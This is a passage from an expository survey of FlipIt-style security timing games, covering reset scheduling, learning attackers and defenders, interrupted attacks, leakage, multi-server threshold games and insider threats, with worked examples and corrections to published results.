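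If k1 is below 0.54k0, deterrence is too expensive, and the defender should announce a slow rate instead:

α0 = k1/(8k0²), to which the attacker's best response is α1 = 1/(4k0)

Suppose a reset is as bad for the defender as losing 3 weeks of control, and a takeover is as bad for the attacker as losing 1.5 weeks. Without an announcement, the defender resets every 12 weeks in equilibrium and the attacker moves every 6. If the defender can announce its schedule in advance, it chooses to reset every 48 weeks, and the attacker responds by moving every 12. Because both players move less often, the defender's benefit rises from 0 to 1/16 and the attacker's from 1/2 to 3/4.

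(Van Dijk and colleagues write that exponential resets beat periodic ones against an attacker who knows the strategy and the rate, provided k1 is less than twice k0. Their own theorems contradict this. At equal costs they give the defender almost 0.5 with periodic resets and 0.13 with exponential ones.)

Announcing a rate gives no such protection against a last-move attacker, who can work out every reset date from one. The defender would have to announce a periodic rate above 1/k1 to get that protection.

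### How people play

So far the players have known each other's costs and calculated perfectly. Nochenson and Grossklags (2013), in *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game*, had 310 people in the United States play against a computer. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person played six 20-second rounds, the first for practice, for a total of 1,860 rounds. The computer moved periodically, with a new interval of 1 to 5 seconds in each round, and never reacted to its opponent.

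Players earned 100 points for each second of control and lost 100 for each move. Participants started each paid round with 10 cents and gained or lost a cent for every 100 points by which they beat the computer or lost to it. Unlike in FlipIt, a second of control taken from the computer counted both as the participant's gain and as the computer's loss, so a move made up for its lost points after half a second of control instead of a full second.

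The best strategy was to move just after the computer each time, which would have earned about 30 cents a round. The average was 11 cents, barely more than the 10 cents for a tie, and the highest was 28. Nochenson and Grossklags gave six groups different amounts of information about the computer's strategy. People who knew that the computer moved at regular intervals earned about 1.5 cents more per round than people who knew nothing. Those who also knew the length of the interval gained about 0.6 cents, which could be due to chance. A group that knew the time of the first move as well gained about 1.4 cents and improved most from round to round.

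*How Task Familiarity and Cognitive Predispositions Impact Behavior in a Security Game* (Grossklags and Reitter, 2014) reanalyzed most of this data together with a second experiment, covering 456 people and 2,736 rounds in all. In the first experiment, each move revealed a timeline of everything that had happened so far. The 151 people in the second saw only the outcome of their latest move and had to remember the rest. They earned about 1.9 cents less per round.

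People also improved with practice. Grossklags and Reitter put the gain at about 2 cents per round, but that figure leaves out another term in their model, under which older players learn more slowly. For a 30-year-old with typical attitudes to risk, their coefficients imply a gain of only about 0.4 cents per round.

These experiments are weak evidence about how companies schedule resets. A 20-second round tests reflexes and timing, whereas a security team sets its policy over months and can do calculations. Participants also learned from every move what their opponent had been doing, which few defenders can. This put them closer to the position of an attacker watching a company with a fixed schedule. Most still came nowhere near the theoretical result in so few rounds, so a real attacker might also need some practice to exploit regular resets fully.

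### A defender who learns from past attacks

A defender who doesn't know how quickly attackers work could try different reset intervals and keep the one that turns out best. Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra (2016), in *When to Reset Your Keys*, treat each possible interval as a slot machine in a multi-armed bandit problem, where a gambler has to find the best of several machines by playing them.

In their game, the attacker sees every reset and immediately starts a new attack, which takes a random time to succeed. The defender doesn't know the probability distribution of that time. If an attack succeeds before the next reset, the defender learns the time of success at that reset. Otherwise the defender learns only that the attack hadn't succeeded yet.

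Long intervals are more informative than short ones. A defender who waits ten days and finds that an attack succeeded on the sixth knows what would have happened with any other interval, while one who resets on the fifth day learns only that five days was short enough. Zheng and colleagues' algorithm therefore keeps using the longest interval it has not ruled out, updates its estimates for all the shorter ones, and drops any interval that looks clearly worse than the best.

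They measure its performance by regret, the extra loss compared with a defender who knew the best interval from the start. With K possible intervals and T resets, the expected regret grows no faster than log(T(K + 1)) + K, apart from constant factors. If the defender can choose any interval within a range, the bound is T^(2/3). In both cases the regret per reset shrinks toward zero as T grows. They also ran 100 simulated trials with 19 intervals between 1 and 10 time units, drawing the attack times from a distribution often used for equipment failures. Their algorithm had much lower long-run regret than an earlier bandit method that didn't use the results from one interval to learn about others.

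If attacks cost money, the attacker may not attack when resets are frequent enough. The defender can't learn from using a long interval that a shorter one would have deterred the attacker, so a modified version of the algorithm tests the short intervals separately until it detects an attack.

The method needs frequent compromises that the defender can observe. Zheng and colleagues have in mind a service like Facebook, which they say received about 600,000 compromised logins a day. Such a service could pool evidence from thousands of similar accounts. The method is much less attractive for the owner of a single valuable secret, because it learns by leaving the resource exposed for the longest interval under consideration, and the first useful observation may be a theft that the owner can't tolerate.

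### An attacker who learns the schedule

Learning is easier for a last-move attacker, who finds out with each move when the defender last moved. Van Dijk and colleagues proposed a Greedy strategy for this attacker, which chooses each wait to maximize the average benefit up to the next move. It requires the attacker to know the probability distribution of the defender's waiting times. It can also fail badly against regular resets. If the attacker's first move comes just before a reset, the attacker expects too short a period of control to justify another move, and so never moves again.

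*QFlip* (Oakley and Oprea, 2019) replaced that knowledge with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each clock tick, QFlip either moves or waits. It keeps a table with an estimated value for each choice, given the time since the defender's last known move, the time since its own last move, or both. Waiting earns a reward of zero, moving while already in control incurs a penalty of k1, and a takeover earns a reward based on the average time between the defender's moves.

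They proved that a version of QFlip converges to the best strategy against regular resets, which is to move immediately after each one. They then tested it with a reset every 50 ticks and takeovers that cost 25. QFlip came close to the best possible benefit, 0.48, within 8,000 ticks under its most favorable settings and within 64,000 when it experimented more. Its average benefit was 5 to 50 percent higher than Greedy's for most takeover costs, mainly because Greedy sometimes quit. It also beat Greedy by 15 percent when the waiting times came from a uniform distribution.

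Random resets took longer to learn. Against exponential resets every 100 ticks on average, Oakley and Oprea's program needed about 16,000 ticks when the takeover cost was low, but up to four million when it was high. The best period grows from 53 ticks at a cost of 10 to 389 at a cost of 90, so the program has to try much longer waits. The general version, which uses both times and works without being given the type of schedule, took about 10 million ticks to come within 0.01 of the best specialized version against uniform and normal waiting times.

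This delay doesn't affect a long-run average, but it matters a great deal in practice. Even the fastest result, 8,000 ticks, covers 160 resets, which would take about three years at one a week. QFlip's learning times are a poor guide to how long a regular schedule would stay secret, though, because an intelligent attacker wouldn't start from an empty table and could spot a weekly schedule after two or three observations.

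*Deep Reinforcement Learning for FlipIt Security Game* (2020) uses neural networks for the same general purpose, to find a cost-effective schedule for actions such as cleaning a machine.

### What a reset tells the defender

A defender can use these learning methods only if resets provide some information, and the amount they provide varies widely between versions of the game. In the table, the people in the experiments count as defenders and the computer as the attacker.

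| Version | What the defender learns from a reset | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Standard game | Nothing | Nothing |
| Button and light | Whether the attacker had control | Whether the defender had control |
| Announced rate | Nothing | The reset rate, before play starts |
| Last-move attacker, including QFlip | Nothing | The time of the last reset, on moving |
| Grossklags and Reitter, first experiment | All moves so far | Nothing |
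| Grossklags and Reitter, second experiment | When the attacker took control, if it had | Nothing |
| Zheng and colleagues | When the attack succeeded, if it had | Every reset, as it happens |

Van Dijk and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that a defender facing a last-move attacker could do strictly better with feedback than without it. They also suggested letting players pay extra for information. For instance, a service could show users their login history and require them to confirm it, which would reveal some thefts but inconvenience every user.

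Many real resets are as uninformative as those in the standard game. Changing a password, for instance, doesn't show whether anyone had stolen it. The defender then has no record of successful attacks to learn from and has to set the schedule from estimates of what a reset and a takeover cost.

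## Attacks that take time and resets that leave a foothold, 2013 to 2017

In FlipIt every takeover succeeds instantly, so the defender can set a reset schedule from estimates of cost alone. A real intruder may need weeks to get from a first stolen password to the target server, and a reset during those weeks can undo the work. Between 2013 and 2017, several groups of researchers added this delay to the game. In their versions the defender must also estimate how long attacks take, and the best schedule depends on this as heavily as on the costs.

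### Resets that interrupt an attack

In *Mitigation of Targeted and Non-Targeted Covert Attacks as a Timing Game*, Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags (2013) changed two of FlipIt's rules. The attacker sees every reset immediately, for example because a stolen password stops working. An attack also takes a random amount of time, and a reset before the attack finishes makes it fail, so the attacker has to spend resources on a new one. The defender still learns nothing about attacks, and loses exactly what the attacker gains.

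Under these rules, the attacker's only sensible choices after each reset are to start a new attack immediately or to give up, since waiting would just shorten the time in control.

Let F(s) be the probability that an attack succeeds within time s of a reset. Let BA be the attacker's gain per unit of time in control, and CD the cost of a reset. At a moment s after a reset, the attacker is in control with probability F(s), so the expected time in control during a reset period δ is the sum of these probabilities, ∫₀^δ F(s) ds. The defender's average loss per unit of time is therefore

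loss = (BA ∫₀^δ F(s) ds + CD)/δ

Putting off the next reset by a moment costs the defender BA·F(δ) per unit of time, because F(δ) is the chance that the attacker is already in. The defender should keep waiting while this is less than the average loss, and reset when the two are equal. Setting BA·F(δ) equal to the loss and rearranging gives

CD/BA = δF(δ) − ∫₀^δ F(s) ds

The left side is the cost of a reset, measured in time like k0 in FlipIt. The right side grows with δ, so the equation has at most one solution, which a computer can find quickly.

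Suppose attack times are exponentially distributed with an average of 10 days, so that F(s) = 1 − exp(−s/10). The equation becomes

CD/BA = 10 − (10 + δ)exp(−δ/10)

This is the equation for a last-move attacker's best period against exponential resets, with the roles swapped. If the defender loses as much from a reset as from one day of the attacker's control, the solution is a reset about every 5.3 days.

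| Cost of a reset, CD/BA (days) | Best reset period (days) | Attacker's control share | Defender's total loss, as a share of BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 22% | 41% |
| 2 | 8.2 | 32% | 56% |
| 5 | 16.8 | 52% | 81% |
| 9 | 38.9 | 75% | 98% |
| 10 or more | never reset | 100% | 100% |

The defender gives up at 10 days because that is the average attack time. A reset sends the attacker back to the beginning, so on average it gains the defender at most the time a new attack takes. If a reset costs more than that, the defender is better off leaving the attacker in control.

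For the same reason, the defender should reset more often as attacks get faster, but only up to a point. With a reset cost of one day, the best interval between resets is 14.9 days when attacks take 100 days on average, 5.3 days when they take 10, and 3.4 days when they take 2. If attacks take a day or less on average, the defender should stop resetting.

### Why a regular schedule is safe here

Laszka and colleagues proved that resetting at equal intervals is the defender's best response, and pointed out that this contradicts the usual lesson from FlipIt, that a defender facing an adaptive attacker should be unpredictable. In their model the attacker sees every reset as it happens, so randomizing the intervals hides nothing and only makes the defender worse off.

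Uneven intervals give the attacker more time in control because the attacker is more likely to be in control late in an interval than early in it. In the example, a 5.3-day interval gives the attacker 1.19 days of control on average. Alternating between intervals of 2.3 and 8.3 days would take the same number of resets but raise the average to 1.45 days, because the long intervals would add more attacker control than the short ones would remove.

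*Mitigating Covert Compromises*, a second 2013 paper by the same three researchers, extended the result to any distribution of attack times. The shape of the distribution matters as much as the average. A defender who knew that every attack took exactly 10 days could reset just before the tenth day and never lose control. The total loss would be 10 percent instead of 41, all of it from resets.

Laszka and colleagues see their result as a theoretical justification for changing passwords and keys at regular intervals. The result supports making any changes regularly, but doesn't show that changes are always worthwhile. By Bowers and colleagues' figures, changing a password burdens the company as much as losing control of the account for 8.5 days, so scheduled changes are worthwhile only if a thief needs longer than that on average to get the new password. If thieves needed 30 days on average,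 the company would do best to change the password about every 32 days, but would still lose about two thirds of the account's value.

### Deterrence with help from spammers

With resets every 5.3 days, each attack brings 1.19 days of control on average. If that control is worth more than the attacker spends on each attack, the attacker will attack after every reset, and this is an equilibrium. If the control is worth less, the game has no equilibrium because, as in FlipIt, the defender stops resetting once the attacker has left, and the attacker then comes back.

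Background attacks can break this cycle. Besides the targeted attacker, Laszka and colleagues included many non-targeted ones, such as spammers looking for any computer they can use. Each has so many possible victims that one defender's schedule doesn't affect its behavior, and successful attacks arrive at a steady average rate. If the spammers alone make it worth resetting often enough to deter the targeted attacker, the defender still has a reason to keep resetting once that attacker stays away, and can end up safer from targeted attacks than if there were no spammers.

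An announced schedule can have the same effect. Suppose each attack in the example costs the attacker one day's worth of control. Without an announcement, the attacker attacks after every reset and the defender's loss is 41 percent. If the defender publicly commits to a reset every 4.8 days, half a day shorter than the unannounced period, the attacker can no longer profit and leaves, and the loss falls to 21 percent.

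In one of Laszka and colleagues' numerical examples, the average attack time is 1 unit, each attack deducts one unit of control from the attacker's score, and background attacks do a tenth as much damage as the targeted attacker. A defender who doesn't announce a reset schedule gives up when each reset deducts more than 1.09 units from their score. One who announces the schedule can keep resetting at deductions of up to 1.93 units. The researchers concluded that defenders should publish their schedules, which is safe in this game because the attacker sees the resets anyway.

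### Taking back control and taking back knowledge

An attacker who has broken into a system once usually finds it easier the second time. A reset that restores the same software and settings removes the intruder, but the intruder can still use what they learned. Moving target defenses address this problem by repeatedly changing details of the system that an attacker needs to know. For example, many operating systems load the parts of a program at new random places in memory each time it starts, so an attacker can't rely on their earlier locations.

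In *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD*, Jones, Outkin and colleagues (2015) at Sandia, a US national laboratory, built a version of FlipIt to find out when such changes are worth the money. PLADD stands for Probabilistic Learning Attacker, Dynamic Defender. Attacks take a random time, and the attacker gets faster after the first success. The attacker pays a fee to start each attack and a running cost for as long as it lasts.

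The defender has two kinds of reset. A take regains control of the system but doesn't interrupt an attack in progress or erase what the attacker has learned. A morph, which normally costs more, regains control, cancels any attack in progress, and makes the attacker's knowledge useless, so the next attack is as slow as the first. Rebuilding a server from the same image would be a take, and rebuilding it with a different layout and new credentials could be a morph.

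The attacker's best timing depends heavily on whether a reset interrupts an attack. Suppose every attack lasts three quarters of a reset period and the defender uses only takes. An attacker who starts straight after each reset controls the system for the last quarter of every period. If the attacker instead waits slightly more than a quarter of a period before starting, the attack succeeds just after the next reset and gives the attacker control for a whole period. The attacker can do this every second period, which raises the share of time in control from a quarter to a half with half as many attacks. Under Laszka and colleagues' rules, the waiting attacker would get nothing because the reset would abort the attack. Jones and colleagues showed that waiting doesn't help in PLADD either if an attack is most likely to succeed early, as it is with exponential attack times.

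The Sandia team looked for the least expensive way to make a rational attacker quit, rather than for an equilibrium, because they thought no serious system owner would willingly accept the steady losses that many equilibria involve. They proved that regular takes can always make such an attacker quit if attack times follow a continuous distribution with a finite average, although the cost may be more than the system is worth.

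With exponential attack times, the break-even period is easy to derive. Let m be the average attack time, a the fee for starting an attack, and b the running cost per unit of time. During a period δ, the attacker spends m(1 − exp(−δ/m)) on average attacking and the rest in control. The chance of having to pay a new starting fee is 1 − exp(−δ/m). The attacker breaks even when

δ = (a + (1 + b)m)(1 − exp(−δ/m))

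(One equation in the Sandia paper has 1 + exp(−δ/m) in the last bracket, but a later one correctly has 1 − exp(−δ/m).)

In the team's examples, each take reduces the defender's payoff by the value of 1 day of control, and each morph reduces it by 3 days' worth. Starting an attack reduces the attacker's payoff by 1 day's worth of control, plus 0.2 for each day the attack lasts. An attacker who knows the system needs 10 days on average to succeed. The formula then gives a take every 5.5 days, which reduces the defender's payoff by 18 percent of the value of control.

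Whether morphs would be better than takes depends on how much time the attacker's knowledge of the system saves. If an attacker without that knowledge needs 100 days on average, a morph every 43 days is enough to make the attacker quit, at a cost of only 7 percent. If such an attacker needs 20 days, morphs would have to come about every 11.5 days, at a cost of 26 percent, and the defender should use takes instead.

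When Jones and colleagues varied the costs and attack speeds, the defender had no use for morphs across a large part of the range, and in the rest usually did best to morph at every reset. The switch between these two policies was usually abrupt, though it was more gradual when attacks cost very little. With exponential attack times, a search of the possible settings found none where mixing takes and morphs beat using only one kind. In one example with uniformly distributed attack times, however, a single take between morphs was best. A company that has to choose a policy based on rough estimates could therefore easily choose the wrong one.

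### Leaks before the takeover and a foothold after it

In both games, an attacker gains nothing until the attack succeeds. Real intruders often collect useful documents along the way, and a company can't make them forget what they have read. A reset may also miss one of the accounts or programs they control. Farhang and Grossklags (2016) tried to include both problems in *FlipLeakage*.

In FlipLeakage, the attacker's hold on the system grows steadily from the start of an attack to 100 percent when the attack succeeds, and the attacker gains in proportion to this hold as it grows. A successful attack earns the attacker a one-time reward, then a steady income until the next reset. A fraction φ of the attacker's hold survives the reset. Farhang and Grossklags assumed that the defender knows nothing about φ, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Resets come at regular intervals, and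 the attacker starts again immediately after each one.

The defender's payoff is the average share of the system that the attacker doesn't hold, minus the cost of resets. Suppose an attack takes time T. If T is shorter than the reset period δ, the attacker's hold climbs from φ to 1 and stays there, so in each period the defender gets

(1 − φ)T/2

If T is longer than δ, the hold climbs from φδ/T to δ/T, and the defender gets

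δ − (1 + φ)δ²/(2T)

Averaging over φ and T, subtracting the cost of the reset and dividing by δ gives the payoff per unit of time.

Farhang and Grossklags worked out the best reset periods for an attack rate of 0.3, or an average attack time of 3.3 units. For reset costs of 0.2 and 0.4, they reported periods of 0.87 and 1.47. They also reported that at costs of 0.7 and above the defender's payoff is negative at every period, so the defender should give up.

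The reported periods don't follow from the paper's payoff formula, because the derivative used to find the maximum contains algebra mistakes. The table compares them with the periods the formula gives. The last column uses Laszka and colleagues' equation for the case where nothing leaks before an attack succeeds and a reset removes the attacker completely.

| Cost of a reset | Period reported in *FlipLeakage* | Period from its payoff formula | Period with no leaks and no foothold |
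|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1.31 |
| 0.4 | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.98 |
| 0.7 | give up | 2.90 | 2.84 |
| 1 | give up | give up | 3.66 |

At a cost of 0.7, the defender's payoff is still positive, at about 0.06. The correct point for giving up is a cost of about 0.92. With this correction, the defender still resets less often as the cost of resetting rises, and eventually stops.

The comparison with the last column matters more than the exact periods. When the reset cost is low, leaks and footholds are a reason to reset more often, because the attacker does damage from the first day. But each reset also recovers less, so the defender gives up resetting at a much lower reset cost, 0.92 instead of 3.3.

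### The loss missing from the payoffs

FlipLeakage is the closest of these games to the theft of a secret. It includes a one-time reward, which Farhang and Grossklags illustrate with a thief who works out a cryptographic key and can then decrypt all the messages collected so far. The attacker's payoff includes this reward in every reset period with a successful attack. That is reasonable if each reset introduces a new key and the thief has new messages to decrypt, but it makes no sense for a product design, because a thief gains nothing by stealing the same design again.

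Counting the reward only once would not fix this. Unless the players discount the future, a single reward has no effect on a long-run average, such as the one used in FlipIt.

The defender's payoff has a different fault, since it includes no loss to match the attacker's reward. If a thief decrypts years of messages, the company's payoff falls only because it lacks control until the next reset, as it would if there were no messages. The reset period in the model therefore depends only on the cost of a reset and the speed of attacks. Two companies with the same reset costs and equally fast attacks would follow the same schedule, even if the first successful attack would cost one a fortune and the other nothing.

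Adding a fixed loss to the defender's payoff for each period in which an attack succeeds would be a poor way to model the theft of a secret that stays stolen, because only the first success matters. With exponential attack times, the added loss would lead the defender to reset less often. The thief can collect the reward only once between resets, so each reset creates another opportunity. With an attack rate of 0.3, the thief would succeed 0.26 times per unit of time if the period were 0.87, and 0.24 times if it were 1.57. The larger the fixed loss, the more the defender would gain by leaving the thief alone. A model of permanent theft has to use the same distributions of attack times to study the first success instead.

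The foothold also doesn't shorten the attack in FlipLeakage. It only increases what the attacker holds early in each period. Suppose a reset period is long enough for 60 percent of an attack, and half the attacker's progress survives each reset. A real intruder would reach 60 percent in the first period, fall back to 30, reach 90 in the second, fall back to 45, and finish during the third. In FlipLeakage the attacker reaches 60 percent in every period and never finishes. Farhang and Grossklags also draw the attack time once for the whole game, so an attacker who is too slow for the first period is too slow for all of them. They left attack times that change from round to round for future work. Their model is therefore too optimistic about defense against an attacker who can save partial progress.

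### Protection, detection and reaction

All of these defenders reset without checking whether anyone has broken in. A company can instead inspect its systems regularly and reset them only if it finds an intrusion. In 1999 the security writer Winn Schwartau proposed judging a defense by how long it holds out against an attack, how long the defender takes to notice a successful one, and how long the defender then takes to respond. In *When to Invest in Security?*, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) turned this idea, called time-based security, into a game.

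They illustrate it with the February 2014 hijacking of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome, which the co-pilot took over and flew to Geneva. Detection took almost no time, because the co-pilot told air traffic control. But the plane landed at 6:02 in the morning, and the Swiss Air Force couldn't send an escort because it didn't fly before 8.

In the game, an attack takes a fixed protection time p to complete. The defender checks the system every tD units of time, and the attacker starts an attack every tA. A check can find an attack only after it is complete. Finding it takes a detection time d, and restoring the system takes a reaction time r. Every check lowers the defender's payoff, and a reset lowers it further, but only when a check has found an attack.

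If the defender checks often enough to deal with each attack before the next one begins, then

defender's control share = 1 − (tD/2 + d + r)/tA

An attacker who gets in keeps control until the next check, which is half a checking interval away on average, and then for as long as the defender takes to detect the attack and respond. The protection time isn't part of this total, because a stronger defense delays the start of each period of control but doesn't shorten it.

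If checks are much rarer than attacks, the formula is

defender's control share = (tA/2 + p)/tD

Another attack begins soon after each reset, and the defender has control only until it succeeds. The attacker then stays until the next check, however quickly the defender could have detected and responded to the attack. Farhang and Grossklags concluded that companies that check often should spend money on faster detection and reaction, and that those that rarely check should make their systems harder to break into. Between these extremes, the times needed to break in, detect the attack and react all matter.

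This advice depends on attacks starting at fixed intervals. An attacker who started again as soon as the defender restored the system would lose more time to a stronger defense, so protection would also be valuable to a company that checks often.

The game's numerical example is less reliable than its formulas. With a protection time of 3, a detection time of 10 and a reaction time of 1, Farhang and Grossklags reported an equilibrium in which the attacker attacks every 14.9 units of time and the defender checks every 28.9. Each check reduces the defender's payoff by as much as losing 5 units of time in control, and each reset by as much as losing 10. By their own formulas, the defender would be in control 36 percent of the time, but checks and resets would subtract the equivalent of 52 percent. The defender would lose less by checking less often, and nothing by never checking, so this isn't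 an equilibrium. The mistake comes from their proof, which assumes that making rare checks even rarer always reduces the defender's payoff. That is true only if the time in control between resets adds more to the payoff than a check and a reset subtract.

### How long real attacks took

To find realistic values for the three times, Farhang and Grossklags searched the VERIS Community Database, a collection of 5,856 publicly reported data breaches up to 2016. Hackers or malicious software caused 1,795 of them, but only 473 of those records included any timing beyond the date of the incident.

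Discovery times were the easiest to find, with exact figures for 150 cases. Victims in these cases took an average of 198 days to discover the breach, with a range from 10 hours to 6 years. A few very long cases raise this average greatly. About a third of the victims had discovered the breach within 60 days, and 72 percent within 198. The true times are probably longer, because the database can't include undiscovered breaches.

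Reaction times are harder to judge. The database is meant to record the time from the first compromise to containment, which should be longer than the time to discovery. The recorded time is shorter in many cases, so Farhang and Grossklags think people often entered only the time they spent on recovery. If so, 58 usable records give an average reaction time of about 10 days, and 22 percent of the victims recovered within a day.

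Protection time was taken as the time from the first compromise until data left the victim's network (exfiltration). Only five records had an exact figure for this.

| Start of incident | Time until data left | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | 2 days | days (no number given) |
| July 2011 | 7 days | 10 days |
| July 2013 | 2 days | 15 days |
| November 2013 | 2 weeks | 1 month |
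| April 2015 | 2 months | 1 year |

In the four cases that allow a comparison, the data had left well before anyone noticed, so detection alone would not have prevented any of these thefts. A scheduled reset might have prevented some, if it had removed the intruder in time. A weekly reset would certainly have come before the data left in the two slowest cases, but it would have had only a 2 in 7 chance of doing so against an intruder who needed two days.

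Farhang and Grossklags also consulted two other incident databases, but neither had timing information. Verizon's annual report on data breaches suggested that attackers usually get in and take data very quickly, but it didn't give exact distributions or make clear which incidents it had counted. Farhang and Grossklags called the lack of timing data a significant omission and urged others to collect more.

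The gap makes these games harder to use in practice. Laszka and colleagues suggested basing the distribution of attack times on statistics of past attacks or on beliefs shared across an industry. Five exfiltration times, all from 2015 or earlier, are far too few to estimate that distribution, so a defender who used them to solve the reset equation would be relying mostly on beliefs.

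## Several servers, limited budgets and insiders, 2014 to 2025

A company usually has more than one server to protect. It may store the same secret on several machines or divide it among them, and some employees can reach those machines without breaking in. From 2014, researchers added these complications to FlipIt, usually one at a time. In most of their versions, a takeover again succeeds instantly.

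### All the servers or any one of them

In *FlipThem* (2014), Laszka, Horvath and colleagues studied two rules for deciding who controls a group of servers. Under the AND rule, the attacker is in control only while holding every server at once, as when a company has split a key among them. Under the OR rule, one server is enough, as when each server has the whole key. Players pay for each server separately, so resetting them all together saves nothing.

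The defender has to decide whether to reset the servers together or at unrelated times. Against a given series of takeovers, this choice doesn't change how long each server is compromised on average, but it changes how much the compromised periods overlap. Under the AND rule the attacker needs these periods to overlap, so the defender should reset the servers at unrelated times. Under the OR rule the defender needs every server to be clean at once, so it is better for the compromised periods to overlap, and the defender should reset the servers together.

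The difference can be large. Suppose there are ten servers, and each player moves on each server at exponentially distributed intervals averaging one week. The attacker uses the better timing for each rule, moving on all ten servers together under AND and at unrelated times under OR. The FlipThem formulas then give the defender the following control shares.

| Rule | Resets at unrelated times | Resets all together |
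|---|---|---|
| AND: attacker needs all ten | 91% | 50% |
| OR: attacker needs any one | 0.1% | 9% |

The number of resets is the same in all four cases. If some servers cost much more to reset than others, Laszka and colleagues advise OR defenders to keep the resets synchronized but reset the servers at different rates, which could mean leaving the expensive ones out of some rounds. Synchronized resets are awkward for a company with customers, because rebuilding every server at once takes the whole service offline.

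They also computed the attacker's best response in an AND game with two servers, one of which the defender resets three times as often as the other. Against exponential resets, the attacker should retake both servers at the end of each cycle and the more frequently reset one once in between. As in FlipIt, regular resets left the attacker with less profit than exponential ones, provided the attacker couldn't see them. When they looked for an equilibrium by letting the players respond to each other in turn, the strategies usually cycled, which suggests that there often isn't an equilibrium.

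### When the attacker needs some of the servers

*Threshold FlipThem* (Leslie, Sherfield and Smart, 2015) covered the cases in between, where the attacker needs to control at least t of the n servers. In some networks, for example, the computers can no longer reach agreement once an attacker controls more than a third of them.

In the simpler of their two games, the attacker takes one server at a time and the defender resets the whole system at once, both at exponentially distributed intervals. The next move is the attacker's with probability α1/(α0 + α1). To hold t servers, the attacker must have made t moves since the last reset, so

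attacker's control share = (α1/(α0 + α1))^t

The total number of servers doesn't matter, only the number the attacker needs. Let k0 be the cost of a full reset, k1 the cost of taking one server, and ρ = k1/k0. The equilibrium rates are

α1 = t/(k0(1 + ρ)^(t+1)) and α0 = ρα1

This equilibrium exists only if ρ is no more than 1/(t − 1). Leslie and colleagues concluded that above that level, the attacker gives up even if the defender hardly ever resets. Their payoff formula contradicts this. Suppose a full reset costs 4 days of control, taking a server costs 1 day, and the attacker needs six servers. At the minimum reset rate in their calculations, the defender resets every 400 days. An attacker who took a server every 20 days would then be in control 75 percent of the time, and the moves would cost only 5 percent of the value of control.

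Above that level the players go round the same cycle as in FlipIt, so the defender has to commit to a schedule to keep the attacker out. The slowest rate that works follows from the same formula:

α0 = (t − 1)^(t−1)/(t^t k1)

| Servers the attacker needs | Attacker's control share in equilibrium | Defender's benefit in equilibrium | Average days between resets that keep the attacker out | Defender's benefit at that rate |
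|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.04 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.10 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.18 | 6.8 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.26 | 9.5 | 0.58 |
| 6 | no equilibrium | no equilibrium | 14.9 | 0.73 |

Making the attacker take over more servers therefore helps, though less than the paper suggests. The table also assumes that a full reset costs the same however many servers there are. That may be roughly true of a cloud system that an administrator can reinstall with one command, but it is false for passwords, where Leslie and colleagues expect the cost to rise faster than the number of users.

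In their second game, the defender resets one randomly chosen server at a time. Each server is then compromised with probability α1/(α0 + α1), independently of the others. With up to seven servers and no restriction on t, the defender always did best when the attacker had to take every server in use. A follow-up, *Multi-rate Threshold FlipThem*, lets costs and strategies differ from server to server.

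### Which servers to leave undefended

A security team can carry out only a limited number of resets a month, even when more would be worthwhile. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* caps the defender's total number of resets per unit of time and the average number of servers the attacker can attack at once. Each server has its own value, reset cost and attack time. As in the 2013 games with interrupted attacks, the attacker sees every reset and loses any attack in progress.

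Suppose attack times are fixed and the attacker starts attacking every server immediately after each reset. Each reset then gives the defender control for as long as the next attack takes. Under the payoff formula, the reset is worth the server's value per day times the attack time in days, minus the cost of the reset. The defender should spend the budget on the servers where this figure is highest, resetting each one just before an attack would succeed.

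Suppose a company can afford three resets every ten days, and the resets cost nothing beyond that.

| Server | Value per day | Days to break in | Value saved per reset | Resets needed for full protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | 5 | $50,000 | every 5 days |
| B | $10,000 | 2 | $20,000 | every 2 days |
| C | $3,000 | 10 | $30,000 | every 10 days |

The company should fully protect A and C and leave B undefended, even though B is as valuable as A. This saves $13,000 a day, while using all three resets on B would save only $6,000.

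A strategic attacker complicates the rule by giving up on A and C, because the company would then want to move some resets to B. The paper finds six types of equilibrium and proves that at least one equilibrium always exists when attack times are fixed. It also gives an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal allocation for a company that announces its schedule in advance.

Leaving B undefended makes sense only if the three servers hold different things. If they all hold the same AI model, protecting A and C achieves very little, because a thief can take the model from B.

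The budget game also treats the servers as unconnected, but an intruder on one machine can often use it to reach the next. Banik, Bopardikar and Hovakimyan (2024) model this movement in *FlipDyn in Graphs*. At each step, both players choose whether to stay at the current machine or move towards a neighboring one. The model is intended for physical systems such as power grids. It adds up losses over a fixed number of steps instead of averaging them over an endless game, so a single large loss still counts.

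### Insiders

A reset shuts out an intruder, but employees who need access for their work get the new password. *Stealthy attacks meets insider threats* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2015) adds a third player to FlipIt, an insider who can sell information to the attacker. The defender moves first, and the attacker and the insider respond. The insider in this game always makes the defender worse off.

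In *Stealthy Attacks with Insider Information* (2016), Feng, Zheng and colleagues let an insider help either side. The defender resets at exponentially distributed intervals, and the attacker notices each reset after a random delay, like a password thief who logs in only occasionally. The insider can shorten this delay for a payment from the attacker, or lengthen it by putting extra effort into defense.

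Feng and colleagues found that insiders with little power tend to help the attacker, while powerful insiders tend to help the defender, and advised companies to take particular care with less powerful staff. But this finding depends on the assumption that a single number sets both how much insiders can change the delay and how large a share of the company's payoff they receive, so anyone who can do serious damage also has a lot to lose. A system administrator on an ordinary salary could do serious damage without having such a large share at stake.

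Their payoff formula also underestimates what the attacker gains. In one example, a takeover costs 1 unit of time and the attacker needs 10 units on average to notice a reset. According to the formula, the attacker just breaks even when resets come every 11 units on average. But the intervals between resets are exponential, so however long the attacker takes to notice one, the expected wait for the next is still 11 units. The attacker can therefore expect 11 units of control from a takeover that costs 1, and would be in control 52 percent of the time. An insider who cut the average delay to 6 units would raise that to 65 percent.

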